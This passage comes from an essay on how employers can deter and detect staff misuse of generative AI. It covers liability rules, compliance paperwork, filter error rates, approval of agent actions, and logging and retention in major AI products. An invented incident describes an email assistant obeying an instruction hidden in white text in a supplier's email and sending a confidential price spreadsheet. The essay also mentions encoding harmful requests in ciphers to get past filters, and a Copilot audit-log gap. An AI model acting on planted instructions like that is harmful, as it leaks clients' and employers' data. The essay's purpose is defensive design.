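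Civil courts usually award damages to match the victim's loss, so few would order a firm to pay ten times the harm, and many firms could not afford it. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that where a firm might be unable to pay, the government could inspect the firm's monitoring and penalise shortcomings before finding any misconduct, which amounts to a positive duty to monitor.

### Announcing monitoring without doing it

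Under strict liability, the firm's cheapest option is to announce monitoring but not do any. If everyone believed the announcement, the chance of an incident would fall to 5% while detection stayed at 10%, and the expected cost would be only $5,000. Staff can work this out too, so they may not believe a firm that really does monitor.

Arlen and Kraakman argue that a duty makes the announcement believable because a court can check afterwards whether the firm did what it promised. But in this example, real monitoring under the prevention defence costs $5,000, the same as a successful bluff, so the defence would work better with a penalty for failing to monitor.

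Strict liability also discourages a firm from acting on what it finds. Once an employee has leaked a file, investigating the leak and telling the client cannot undo it, but may cost the firm $1 million. A defence available only to firms that investigate and report leaks would give them a reason to do both.

Monitoring an AI agent differs from monitoring an employee because the agent does not fear being caught. DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that an AI system has no career or professional standing to protect. If an AI assistant emails the wrong client on its own initiative, reviewing its messages a week later may help the firm fix the fault but has no deterrent effect. Checking the email before it is sent would prevent the harm, so strict liability gives the firm more reason to pay for that check.

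### Which misuse victims can see

If victims always discover the wrong, monitoring cannot expose the firm to additional claims. Strict liability alone then makes monitoring worthwhile, as the last row of the table shows.

Victims see some AI misuse immediately. A colleague who receives an abusive message knows about it, and so does a shopper whose new chair has a scratch that the photo didn't show. Opponents in court can look up a false citation. But the victim of a sexualised image may not find out for months if co-workers share it in a private chat.

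Other misuse may never come to light. A customer is unlikely to learn that an employee pasted her details into a public chatbot. The supplier that refunds a buyer for a dent added to a photo with AI may believe the photo is real. A job applicant can't see that a manager asked an AI assistant to rank 80 CVs, and an invented contract clause may go unnoticed until the parties have a dispute. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case in an experiment. An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system to get feedback on it. The friend might never have known if strangers had not extracted long passages and posted them online, which led the publisher to cancel the book deal.

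A victim who sees the harm may be unable to connect it to the firm. For example, someone who receives an anonymous deepfake doesn't know whether a colleague made it. The firm's records might show that a colleague did, so investigating could expose the firm to a claim that the victim couldn't otherwise prove. If everyone already knows that the firm is responsible but not who the culprit is, finding the culprit doesn't increase the firm's liability.

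The model leaves out the firm's own losses. A salesperson who takes the client list to a competitor hurts the firm directly, so the firm has a reason to look for such misuse regardless of its legal liability. It has much less reason to look for employees generating images of colleagues. In England, the firm would probably not be liable at common law for an image made out of personal spite, so outside the anti-harassment statutes, vicarious liability gives it little incentive either to look for such images or to avoid looking.

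### How jurors divide the blame

The example also assumes that the firm pays the full $1 million. A US jury might divide fault between several parties, and if the victim is partly at fault, most states reduce or deny compensation.

Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 US adults to act as jurors, each in two of four invented cases about accidental harm involving AI. The participants first divided fault among the victim, the person who used the AI system, the company behind the system and the system itself. About 36% gave the system some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

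In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the system, at least part of its share moved to the victim or the user rather than the company. Much of this shift was arithmetic, because removing the system and scaling up the other three shares in proportion increases all of them. In 27% of the judgments, though, the victim or the user received more blame than proportional scaling would give them.

The study provides little evidence about employers because none of its cases had one as a defendant. The company that Nguyen and colleagues call the deployer had developed the system, so it is the provider in the EU AI Act's terms. If the user were an employee doing their job, a vicariously liable employer would have to pay for the blame that shifted to the user, but blame that shifted to the victim would reduce what the employer paid.

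Neither shift would have much effect on the decision to monitor. If misuse is hidden, as in the first row of the table, not monitoring is cheaper whatever the damages. If victims always discover it, monitoring remains worthwhile unless the firm's payment falls from $1 million to below $100,000. The division of fault has more effect on whether victims get their money.

### The paperwork objection

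The main objection to duties and defences is that they may reward firms for producing documents rather than preventing misuse. Suppose courts accepted a written policy and an annual e-learning module, together costing $1,000 a year, as adequate prevention. The firm would buy those rather than spend $5,000 on monitoring. If they changed nobody's behaviour, expected harm would stay at $100,000, and the result would be worse than under strict liability because even victims who discovered the misuse would recover nothing from the firm.

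Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that much of US law has this problem. Companies can easily copy the outward signs of a good compliance programme, and courts struggle to tell whether a programme works, especially after the event. Companies that mean to break the law can therefore buy protection. Honest companies also have to buy programmes that may do nothing, because courts treat firms without them harshly.

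Krawiec's examples include harassment cases. In a 2002 case, an appeal court ruled for a Tennessee state agency because it had a policy, a two-hour training session and a complaints procedure that the victim had not used. In *Madray v. Publix Supermarkets* (2000), the court held that the employer did not know about the harassment, because the employee had complained informally to three managers instead of using the channels named in its policy.

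Judges seem to defer to employers' formal anti-discrimination procedures quite often. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies become symbols of compliance within organisations and then influence how judges understand compliance. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) analysed a representative sample of federal employment discrimination opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It found that employers had a large advantage when judges inferred that no discrimination had occurred because formal procedures existed, without examining those procedures properly. The two papers use the same data, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Judges may also have been more willing to defer when the employee's case was weak for other reasons.

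It is harder to establish whether compliance programmes prevent misconduct. Krawiec found only three large studies of the kind of programme that US sentencing guidelines recommend, and none showed that it deterred illegal conduct. The most recent compared companies' programmes with their workplace safety violations. The programmes made no difference to violations overall, and companies with more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeated ones. The researchers suspected that some companies had programmes only for show. But a company may adopt a programme because it has been in trouble, which would produce the same pattern. Krawiec accepts that most managers are probably sincere and that the evidence, which is now more than 20 years old, is thin.

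#### Replies to the objection

Arlen and Kraakman reply that even a poorly specified duty will produce some monitoring, while strict liability may produce none. This is convincing only if the duty requires monitoring. Krawiec's criticism applies in full to a duty that a firm can satisfy with a policy and a training record.

Courts can also examine programmes more closely, as the British tribunal did when it rejected the stale training in *Allay v Gehlen*. Keeping some liability for firms that comply, as Arlen and Kraakman recommend, would limit what a firm can gain from impressive paperwork.

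Some precautions for AI are easier to check than a company's ethical culture. Arlen and Kraakman note that courts judge lasting equipment, such as cameras and tape recorders, more reliably than human effort. An inspector can upload a photograph of an invented person and see whether the firm's image editor will undress them. Checking whether someone reads alerts carefully is much harder, and a firm could easily have excellent software whose warnings nobody acts on.

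### What safety inspections achieved

The best evidence that preventive regulation can work comes from workplace safety in California. From 1996 to 2006, the state's regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen.

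Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 18% and 8% to 51%. Levine and colleagues found no evidence that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or firms' chances of survival. Levine (2012) told Congress that the fall in injuries seemed to last at least five years.

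The study was not quite a randomised trial, because although Cal/OSHA chose the inspected firms at random, the researchers did not have the list it chose from and had to find their own comparison group. The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as "moderate". According to Levine, most other studies also found that at least some inspections reduced injuries, but several older ones found no effect.

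The results support inspections more than a duty by itself, because both groups of firms had the same legal duties throughout and only one group was inspected. If no regulator checked compliance with a positive duty on AI, the expected penalty would be close to zero, and the firm in the worked example would have no new reason to monitor. Britain's harassment duty runs that risk because its regulator received no extra money.

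The comparison with AI is also loose. The firms averaged 34 employees, and each had a single site in a high-hazard industry. Cal/OSHA's inspectors had established standards to apply, whereas little good practice exists for generative AI. A missing machine guard is easier to see than an employee's private use of an image generator. Levine and colleagues did not measure whether the threat of inspection improved firms that were not inspected, so the total effect may have been larger than they found.

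The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than employers' own injury records, because inspections often make employers keep better records. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. An employer that starts to look for AI misuse will probably record more of it too. If an AI regulator treated the increase as proof of failure, it would punish firms for monitoring, just as strict liability can.

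AI misuse has no equivalent of workers' compensation claims, so researchers would need another measure that does not depend on the employer's records, such as an anonymous staff survey. A regulator could then choose some employers at random for AI inspections and use that measure to test whether the inspections reduced misuse.

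## Assessing risks and limiting what staff and models can do

An inspector visiting the firm of 2,000 people would probably ask for its risk assessment first, and then check whether the controls in it work. The inspector could not check an entry such as "AI misuse: medium risk, covered by policy", so a useful assessment describes particular misuses and names the control that should stop each one.

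### The misuse risk assessment

The firm first has to find out which generative models it has. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US standards agency's profile of generative AI risks, suggests keeping an inventory and deciding explicitly whether to leave out models embedded in other software. Leaving them out would be risky because suppliers add image generation to design and presentation programs. A firm could restrict its assistant's photo editor and overlook a second one in one of those programs.

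The firm then lists the ways people could misuse each function. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to document specific harmful uses of a model alongside the intended ones. It also suggests asking whether the model could harm people "regardless of if it fails or succeeds". An employer should ask this too, because a photo editor that makes flawless fakes would pass quality tests but could still harm people.

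The main entries might look like this:

| Function and misuse | Who could do it, and who would suffer | Likelihood and seriousness | Main control | Owner | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo editor: sexualised image of a colleague | Anyone with the editor; the colleague | Once every few years; very serious | Only 40 marketing staff have the editor, and it opens only product pictures | Head of marketing | June 2027, or any complaint or new image function |
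| Photo editor: hidden defect in a product | Marketing staff; customers | Several times a year; moderate | A second person compares the picture with the original | Head of marketing | June 2027, or a customer complaint |
| Text: abusive messages to a colleague | Anyone; the colleague | Once or twice a year; serious | Named accounts, a filter and a trusted way to complain | HR director | June 2027, or any complaint |
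| Text: summary with an invented clause | Anyone who writes to clients; the client | Weekly; usually minor, sometimes serious | The sender checks it against the contract | Head of client services | March 2027, or an error that reaches a client |
| File search: salary or grievance files | Anyone, often by accident; all staff | Almost certain while folders are open; serious | The firm closes open folders before launch | IT director | Before launch, then every three months |
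| File search: client list for a competitor | Sales staff; the firm and its clients | Once a year; serious | Daily limit on client records | Sales director | Whenever a salesperson resigns |
| Email: confidential file sent to an outsider | Any user, or an outsider who tricks the assistant; clients | Monthly; from minor to very serious | A person approves external emails | Operations director | Any change of model |

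The frequencies are estimates for an imaginary firm, and a real firm's figures for deliberate misuse would be little more than guesses. NIST suggests that an organisation document the risks it can't measure and explain why it can't measure them.

Even rough frequencies are more useful than multiplying two scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and severity, a common method in risk registers. Under that method, a trivial error that happens every week (5 × 1) and a rare sexual humiliation (1 × 5) both score 5. Nobody can check later whether a score was right, but a firm that expected one fake image every few years and received three complaints by summer would know its estimate was wrong.

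The owner of each entry needs the power to change the control. If only the IT department could switch off the photo editor, a complaint to the head of marketing on Friday evening might wait until Monday. The board should also see the most serious entries. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a NIST draft (Witte, 2026), recommends using registers of technology risks as input to a risk profile for the whole organisation.

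### Removing or narrowing a function

Safety law puts removing a hazard first, and with software this can take little work. If the supplier provides the right setting, an administrator can turn off photo editing for 1,960 people in a few minutes. No prompt can get round a function that isn't there, and most staff lose only minor uses, such as making an occasional birthday card. The control fails if an update switches the function back on, so someone should test it from an ordinary account after each update. It also has no effect on free apps on people's phones.

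The 40 marketing staff still need an image editor, but a more limited one would be enough. A ban on editing photographs of real people would depend on the software recognising that a picture contains a person, and it will sometimes be wrong. The ban would also stop legitimate work, such as replacing the background behind a customer who has agreed to appear in a brochure.

An editor that opens only a library of product pictures is more dependable than one that has to recognise what a picture shows. Marketing could edit pictures of people in software without generative functions. Only two or three employees should be able to add files to the library, or someone could save a colleague's portrait there.

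The firm could also instruct the model to refuse edits to photographs of staff. This takes almost no effort and will stop some casual attempts. But it works only while the model follows the instruction, and a determined user can keep rephrasing the request.

### Permissions and named accounts

The main principle is least privilege, which NIST (2026) describes in a draft outline on predictive AI as giving users, models and other software the minimum access they need for their tasks. An assistant that searches files should therefore have only the access rights of the person asking. If the firm instead gave the assistant one account that could open everything, it would be relying on the model to withhold grievance files from people who aren't allowed to read them.

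Even a well-designed AI search tool will expose the salary folder if everyone can open it. Before launch, the firm has to find the folders that are open to all staff, ask their owners who needs them, and close them to everyone else. It should then sign in with a junior account from each department and ask the tool about pay, grievances and redundancies. The clean-up could take weeks, and some people will lose access to files they need. Without a quick way to get it back, they will start emailing each other copies.

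Permissions don't stop people from misusing data they are entitled to see. A salesperson who plans to join a competitor still needs client records to do their current job. The firm could show salespeople only their own clients, limit each of them to 50 records a day, and lower the limit when someone resigns. A salesperson could still collect 1,000 records over 20 working days before resigning, so the limit mainly slows theft and makes it easier to notice.

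Every user also needs a named account with a second login step, such as a code from a phone. The second step adds a few seconds at login. With named accounts, the firm can give people access to different functions, remove access on the day someone leaves, and trace misuse to an account, which may deter some people. An account name is evidence of who made an image, but not proof, because colleagues sometimes share passwords or leave computers unlocked.

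### Filters and their errors

A filter is usually a second model that scores how likely a request or output is to be harmful and blocks anything above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work.

Filters vary widely in quality. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) tested several on 238 harmless items and 369 violations. Its own filter wrongly blocked one harmless item (0.42%) and missed six violations (1.63%). A weaker one blocked 85 harmless items (35.71%) and missed 57 violations (15.45%).

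Suppose staff send the assistant 10,000 requests a day and one is misuse. At these rates, the better filter would block about 42 legitimate requests a day and have a 98% chance of catching the misuse. The weaker one would block about 3,570 legitimate requests and have an 85% chance. Even with the better filter, nearly all blocked requests would be legitimate, so the firm should not treat a block as evidence of wrongdoing.

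The 0.42% rate is based on a single error, and the true rate could be above 2%, which would mean more than 200 wrong blocks a day. But the harmless test items seem to have dealt with sensitive subjects, so ordinary office work might cause fewer wrong blocks.

Filters wrongly block many requests because they react to alarming words. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) explains that a filter may flag a harmless request if it focuses on such words and ignores their context. *COGNIT-Guard* reports that false alarms from a filter without specialised training rose by 84.2% when words about punishment were added to neutral questions. At the firm, this would probably affect HR staff most, because an investigator who asks for a summary of a harassment complaint has to use the same words as a harasser.

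*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filter models and found that they varied widely in how they balanced blocking safe content against missing unsafe content. Two well-known model families, ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard-2, blocked safe content at a much higher rate than they missed unsafe content. Users could also get harmful requests past filters by encoding them, for example with a simple cipher. Few office workers would think of that themselves, but people share such tricks online.

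These three papers measured filters on text, so their results are weak evidence of how well a photo editor's filter works. The firm needs the supplier's results for images and should run a small test of its own. If it tried 300 ordinary requests from different departments and the filter blocked none, the true rate of wrong blocks would probably be below 1%. The firm should also check whether the editor will remove the clothes from an invented person in a photograph.

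Filters fail when the harm depends on facts outside the request, such as a salesperson's plan to resign. If they keep blocking a legitimate request, the person may finish the job in a public chatbot, so the firm needs someone who can quickly correct wrong blocks.

### Approval before an agent acts

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which covers the data a system can reach, from action control, which covers what the system may do. The firm might let its assistant read a client's file and draft an email, but not send the email or delete the file.

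The software that carries out the action should enforce this limit. When the assistant tries to send an email, the software holds it and shows the user the recipient, the text and any attachments. If an outsider has tricked the assistant into trying to send a price list, the email still can't go out until a person approves it. Instructing the model to ask first would be weaker, because the outsider's input might cause it to ignore that instruction.

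If 2,000 people each approved five emails a day and spent ten seconds on each, approvals would take about 28 working hours a day. After a few hundred harmless emails, many people would probably click without reading. The firm could require approval only for emails that leave the firm, carry attachments or go to many people. It could also keep deleted files for 30 days, so that staff could restore any deleted by mistake.

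Requiring the user's approval does not stop a dishonest user. An employee who has the assistant write an email requesting payment in a manager's name will approve that email. Requests for payment and exports of many client records therefore need approval from a second person.

Software can check an agent's actions in place of a person, but it may block a lot of harmless work. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested automatic checks on simulated robots, which completed 61.87% of safe tasks without checks. One filter that examined the robot's plan raised false alarms on 26.76% of safe tasks and cut completion to 45.15%. It raised fewer false alarms when it could also see the robot's camera image, but the researchers suggest that the leniency that spares harmless instructions also lets attacks through. Another filter, used at an earlier stage, left completion at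 59.20%. The slowest check made tasks take about 20 times as long. Office work is different, but an employer should measure the same effects before replacing human approval with software.

### Rules and training

Rules and training can cover behaviour that software doesn't detect, such as forwarding a summary without reading it. They take up little of legitimate users' time. A rule should describe a particular act. "Do not make or share fake images of colleagues, even as a joke" is clearer than "use AI responsibly". NIST suggests that acceptable-use policies also cover contractors and consultants, whom an employer can easily forget.

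#### The phishing experiments

The best evidence on whether workplace training changes careless behaviour comes from research on phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or install harmful software. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month experiment with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US health system.

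The organisation sent staff ten different fake phishing emails over the period, and each person received one a month. It randomly divided staff into five groups. When people in four of the groups clicked the link, they saw one of four kinds of training page. People in the fifth group saw only an error message.

Training reduced the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points, which in a firm of 2,000 would mean about 34 fewer people clicking on each fake email. The wording of the email made far more difference. According to HR Dive, 1.8% of employees clicked a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked one about a change to the vacation policy.

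Few people paid attention to the training. More than half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Staff also had to take a separate online security course every year. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had completed it and how often they clicked. People who were overdue clicked no more often than those who had finished it in the past month. This part of the study was not randomised, but the result is still discouraging for an employer whose main protection against careless AI use is an annual course.

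Two earlier studies at other companies reached similar conclusions. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) found that training pages shown after employees clicked a phishing link were ineffective and could do harm. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024) concluded that such training works mostly by reminding employees of the threat, since few of them read the content, and that even the most susceptible employees mainly lacked attention rather than knowledge.

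People probably fail to check AI summaries through inattention too, since most who use a chatbot at work have heard that it makes mistakes. A short reminder when someone attaches an AI summary to an external email might therefore work better than another course, though these studies did not test that. Requiring each claim in a summary to link to its source paragraph would make checking quicker. HR Dive notes that the San Diego researchers also favoured technical measures, such as password managers that work only on the correct website.

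Reporting by staff looks more promising. *Phishing in Organizations* found that employees' reports of suspicious emails were an effective way for the company to detect phishing, with little extra work. Staff could similarly report invented citations or an open folder that the assistant has found. This would help less with fake images, because the people who receive them may be the culprit's friends.

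#### Harassment training

By 1997, 75% of American companies had mandatory harassment training for all employees and 95% had grievance procedures, according to Kalev (2020). It is hard to tell whether these programmes reduce harassment, because victims often stay silent.

Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, therefore used an indirect measure, the share of managers who are women. Harassment makes women quit, so this share should rise after a company introduces a programme that works. They followed 805 US companies over 32 years. The share rose after companies introduced training for managers, which treats them as allies of victims and teaches them how to intervene. Training for all employees, which treats them as suspects, could backfire. Grievance procedures were followed by fewer women managers, and surveys suggest that the procedures provoke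 retaliation.

These results don't prove cause and effect, because many other things affect how many women become managers and companies chose when to start a programme. They still suggest that the firm should put more of its effort into teaching managers what to do when someone shows them a fake image, and less into warning 2,000 people not to make one.

Better-designed training for employees may help more. *Testing the effectiveness of interactive training on sexual harassment and assault in field science* studied a 90-minute session for field staff at a US state agency and compared them with untrained colleagues. The session improved participants' knowledge of how to prevent harassment and their confidence that they could, and both gains lasted several months. Their intention to act improved less. None of these outcomes measures how much harassment took place.

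British tribunals and the EU's AI literacy rule both call for training, so an employer can't drop it. But training should not be the only control for any serious risk in the assessment.

### What the supplier has to provide

An employer controls accounts, folders, rules and approvals itself, but it usually can't see how a licensed assistant's filters work. Most of what it needs from the supplier has to be in the contract:

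- results of tests for the misuses in the risk assessment, including known ways round the filters;
- settings that limit functions by role and hold an agent's actions for approval;
- notice before the supplier changes the model, with new functions off by default;
- a promise not to use the firm's data for other purposes, and to delete it on request;
- prompt warning of serious incidents, and a fixed response time for urgent help;
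- the right to run tests, and access to the logs the firm needs.

NIST recommends several of these terms, including notice of serious incidents and the right to evaluate the supplier's processes. It also advises organisations to look for unusual terms that may "amplify or defer liability in unexpected ways". For example, a supplier might advertise "enterprise-grade safety" but disclaim all responsibility for its image filter.

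Notice of model changes matters because a filter may stop working after an update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines one cause, in which a filter that reads the model's internal signals stays the same while the model changes. The paper counts a filter as damaged if its false alarms at least double or fall by at least half. A fall may mean that the filter has also stopped catching misuse, though it can look like an improvement to staff. After each update, the firm can repeat its 300 ordinary requests to detect changes in false alarms and its misuse tests to detect missed misuse.

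A firm with 2,000 staff has little bargaining power with a large AI company and may have to accept standard terms. It can still choose between products, and it should check which settings each one offers before signing. If the supplier won't provide test results for a risky function, the firm can leave that function off. In the EU, suppliers must now have adequate safeguards against sexualised images, so they have less excuse for refusing to show that those safeguards work.

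### Unapproved AI use

None of these controls apply when an employee pastes a client list into a personal chatbot account. Banning this may hide the problem, because an employee who has broken the ban has a strong reason not to report a leak or ask for help. The firm then loses its chance to have the data deleted or to warn the client.

For example, suppose staff leak client data to public chatbots 20 times a year and report 12 of those leaks in time for the firm to get the data deleted. That leaves 8 leaks unrepaired. If a ban halved the leaks to 10 but staff were afraid to report them and disclosed only one in time, 9 would remain unrepaired and clients would be slightly worse off. With different numbers, the ban could leave clients better off, and the surveys that link bans with more misuse don't show which outcome is typical.

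A ban is easier to follow if the firm offers a good alternative. NIST suggests keeping a list of approved AI tools and suppliers. The firm could add a simple form for requesting a new tool, promise an answer within a week, and publish its reasons for refusing. Requests would also show where the official assistant falls short. If 30 people ask for the same transcription service, the firm should probably license one.

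Not everyone will use an approved tool, as Deloitte's workforce survey found. The firm can block well-known chatbots on its own network and stop people from copying its most sensitive files to personal devices. These blocks prevent careless misuse, but they also hinder legitimate research, and someone with a phone can still photograph a screen. It also helps to treat people who promptly report an honest mistake more leniently than people who hide one.

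### NIST and ISO standards as benchmarks

NIST's generative AI profile is a useful checklist for the risk assessment. It advises organisations to document foreseeable misuse, to have policies and mechanisms that prevent non-consensual intimate images, and to be able to deactivate a system. But NIST wrote it for voluntary use and published it in July 2024, before assistants that act on their own became common. The reference page *NIST AI 600-1* notes that the profile doesn't extend to AI agents, so it gives the firm little help with the email function.

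NIST is also writing more detailed "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI. It plans separate overlays for generative assistants and for agents. So far it has posted only an outline for predictive AI, and in January it expected to finish the series in 2027. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), was renamed in October after an executive order required US agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

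NIST's overlays will focus on keeping information confidential, accurate and available, so they should be useful for file search and email, where least privilege and output filtering matter most. But a sexualised picture of a colleague may not breach any of those three aims, so a firm that relied on the overlays alone could miss its most serious risk. NIST says organisations "are not required to use the provided overlays".

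ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires a policy, assigned responsibilities, assessments of risks and of effects on people, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. Unlike NIST's profile, it allows outside auditors to certify an organisation. The reference page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* calls it "the certifiable complement" to NIST's work.

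None of these documents binds a private employer by itself, though a customer can require compliance with one in a contract. NIST's profile can support a defence under Texas's AI Act, but elsewhere the documents matter mostly as evidence. A claimant could ask why an employer had done nothing about fake intimate images when NIST had published advice on them in 2024. An employer that had taken precautions could cite the same advice to show they were reasonable, but a British tribunal could still find that it had failed to take another reasonable step.

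An ISO certificate deserves particular caution because it shows that auditors found a working management system, but not that they tested whether the firm's image editor could undress a person in a photograph. The certified organisation also chooses which activities the certificate covers, so a supplier's certificate might cover its cloud service but not the image tool the firm wants to buy.

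## What an organisation needs to log and how long to keep it

The firm needs logs to show whether its image filter was working on a given day and who was using the editor at the time, because an auditor's certificate can't show either. Logs are stored records of who used an AI system, when, and with what input, output and actions.

### Three jobs for a log

Under a positive duty, logs should help the organisation find misuse, reconstruct incidents and prove that its precautions were working, and these tasks require different data.

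To find misuse, the firm needs a little data about everyone, and needs it quickly. Counts are often enough. If one salesperson's account opens 50 client records a day for three weeks, the firm can see that this is unusual without reading any prompts. But counts won't reveal an insulting message or an invented contract clause, because the problem is in the text.

To reconstruct an incident, the firm needs a complete record of the event, in order. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a chain of records covering the source data, the model's inferences and recommendations, the decision, the action and its effects. They would also log each handoff of work between AI agents, since the record would otherwise end there.

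A firm proves it took precautions mostly with records about itself: its settings on a given date, who had the photo editor, the test results after each update, and who reviewed the logs and what they did in response. These records need dates because a settings page shows only the current settings. The law firm Gordon Rees had an AI policy but no record that Cassie Preston had acknowledged it, and a complete archive of her prompts would not have filled that gap.

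### A log entry and the incident behind it

In this invented example, an account manager at the firm of 2,000 asks the assistant to answer a supplier's email. The reply goes out with a confidential spreadsheet showing what the firm pays the supplier's competitors. A full log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Account | Account manager's named account, on a company laptop, after a second login step |
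| Time | 9 November 2026, 14:02:11 to 14:03:26 |
| Tool and model version | Email assistant; model updated on 3 November; version 17 of the firm's own instructions |
| Input | "Answer this supplier's questions and attach anything they need" |
| Files retrieved | The supplier's email of 13:48; "Supplier prices 2027", labelled confidential |
| Output | A polite reply of 120 words with the spreadsheet attached |
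| Filter decisions | Abuse filter: passed. Hidden-instruction check: passed. Confidential-label check: warned the user but did not block |
| Action | Sent the email to the supplier at 14:03:26 |
| Human approval | The account manager, three seconds after the draft appeared, without opening the attachment |

The investigator opens the supplier's email and finds an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to attach the latest price comparison. The account manager's request was innocent but rather broad. The assistant followed the hidden instruction. One check missed it, another only displayed a warning, and the account manager clicked through the warning.

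The firm can now block confidential attachments to outside addresses, search other emails for the same hidden line, and test whether the 3 November model is easier to trick than the previous one. The firm also knows that the account manager was careless but not dishonest.

If the firm had kept only metadata (who and when, without content), it would know that the account manager's account opened a confidential price file and emailed the supplier about a minute later. A deliberate leak would leave the same log entries. The supplier's email might still be in the mailbox, but nobody would have a particular reason to check it for white text, and the account manager would have no record of the original request.

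Metadata is more useful for some other incidents. It can show that a departing salesperson opened 1,000 client records, or which of the 40 marketing staff used the photo editor on a particular afternoon, though not what they did to the photograph.

### What the main products record

The big suppliers tend to store events and content separately. Microsoft automatically logs who used its Copilot assistant, when and in which program, and which files Copilot read or changed. The record can include a file's sensitivity label, the model version, any policy that blocked access, and whether Microsoft detected an attempt to manipulate Copilot through a file. Microsoft's list of common fields doesn't include a person's approval of an action, so an organisation using Copilot may have to log approvals in the software that carries out the action.

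These records leave out the prompt and the response, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026). Copilot stores both in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where an investigator can search for them with a separate tool.

Anthropic divides its records for Claude Enterprise in much the same way. Its audit logs show that someone created, renamed or deleted a chat, but exclude the chat's content, which firms get through a separate service, the Compliance API. Some records exist only for periods when the firm has that service turned on, and Anthropic warns that the gaps cannot be filled later, so a firm should turn it on before giving staff accounts. A beta version also covers Cowork and Claude Code, which carry out longer tasks, but Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* lists several exceptions,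 including sessions that run on other companies' cloud platforms.

Google's office software logs one event for each Drive file that the Gemini assistant opens to answer a query (Google, 2024). Google (2025) announced a similar event for Gmail messages. In Gemini Enterprise, a separate product, an administrator has to turn on logging for both data access and prompts and responses, IT Brief New Zealand reports. A firm that assumed both were on by default might discover its mistake only after an incident.

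OpenAI's compliance record for ChatGPT Enterprise includes conversations, uploaded files and memories (details the assistant saves for later chats). In March 2026 OpenAI introduced a new system for conversation logs and said it would remove the old one in June. A firm that missed the notice could have stopped collecting logs that summer without realising it, so someone should check regularly that new records are still arriving.

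Retention also varies a great deal, as documentation from Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI shows:

| Product | How long prompts and responses last | Gap to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Depends on the firm's retention policy | Legal holds don't preserve Copilot's memories |
| Gemini app | 18 months by default, if history is on | About three days if history is off and no other rule applies |
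| Gemini inside Gmail, Docs and similar apps | From 90 days to indefinitely, as the firm chooses | The holds available for the Gemini app don't apply |
| Gemini Notebook | Until the session ends | Only metadata remains |
| Claude Enterprise | Indefinitely by default; the shortest custom period is 30 days | Users can delete chats |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Indefinitely by default; the shortest custom period is 90 days | Users can delete chats |

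Gemini Notebook is the clearest example of a tool that logs metadata but not content. In September 2026, Google gave administrators logs of users' actions in the tool, including their identity and IP address (*Introducing comprehensive audit logs for Gemini Notebook in the Workspace Admin console*, 2026). If someone used it to summarise a leaked grievance file, the firm could see the activity but not the questions or answers.

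Event records have their own time limits. Microsoft keeps Copilot event records for 180 days by default. Keeping them for up to a year requires a more expensive licence, and keeping them for ten years also requires an add-on. Anthropic's export button covers the past 180 days. Fivetran's tool for copying data between systems can fetch only the last 30 days of OpenAI's message logs, according to its documentation, *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, so a firm using it has to copy them at least every 30 days.

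### When Copilot left a file out of the log

In 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found that Copilot could use a file's contents without naming the file in the audit log. Exploiting the flaw required no sophisticated attack, and Korman came across it by chance. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures*, he reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it that August. He published the details after Microsoft said it would not tell customers.

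Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the fix by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it. This time the audit record listed the files Copilot had consulted. This was a single test by one person, but it was an appropriate one.

Because of the flaw, the lack of an entry in an employer's audit log from before the fix doesn't prove that nobody used Copilot to read a particular file, such as a grievance file. The employer can look for similar gaps by planting a harmless file, asking the assistant about it in several ways, and checking that each request appears in the log. It should repeat this check, along with its filter tests, after major updates.

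### An unfinished international standard

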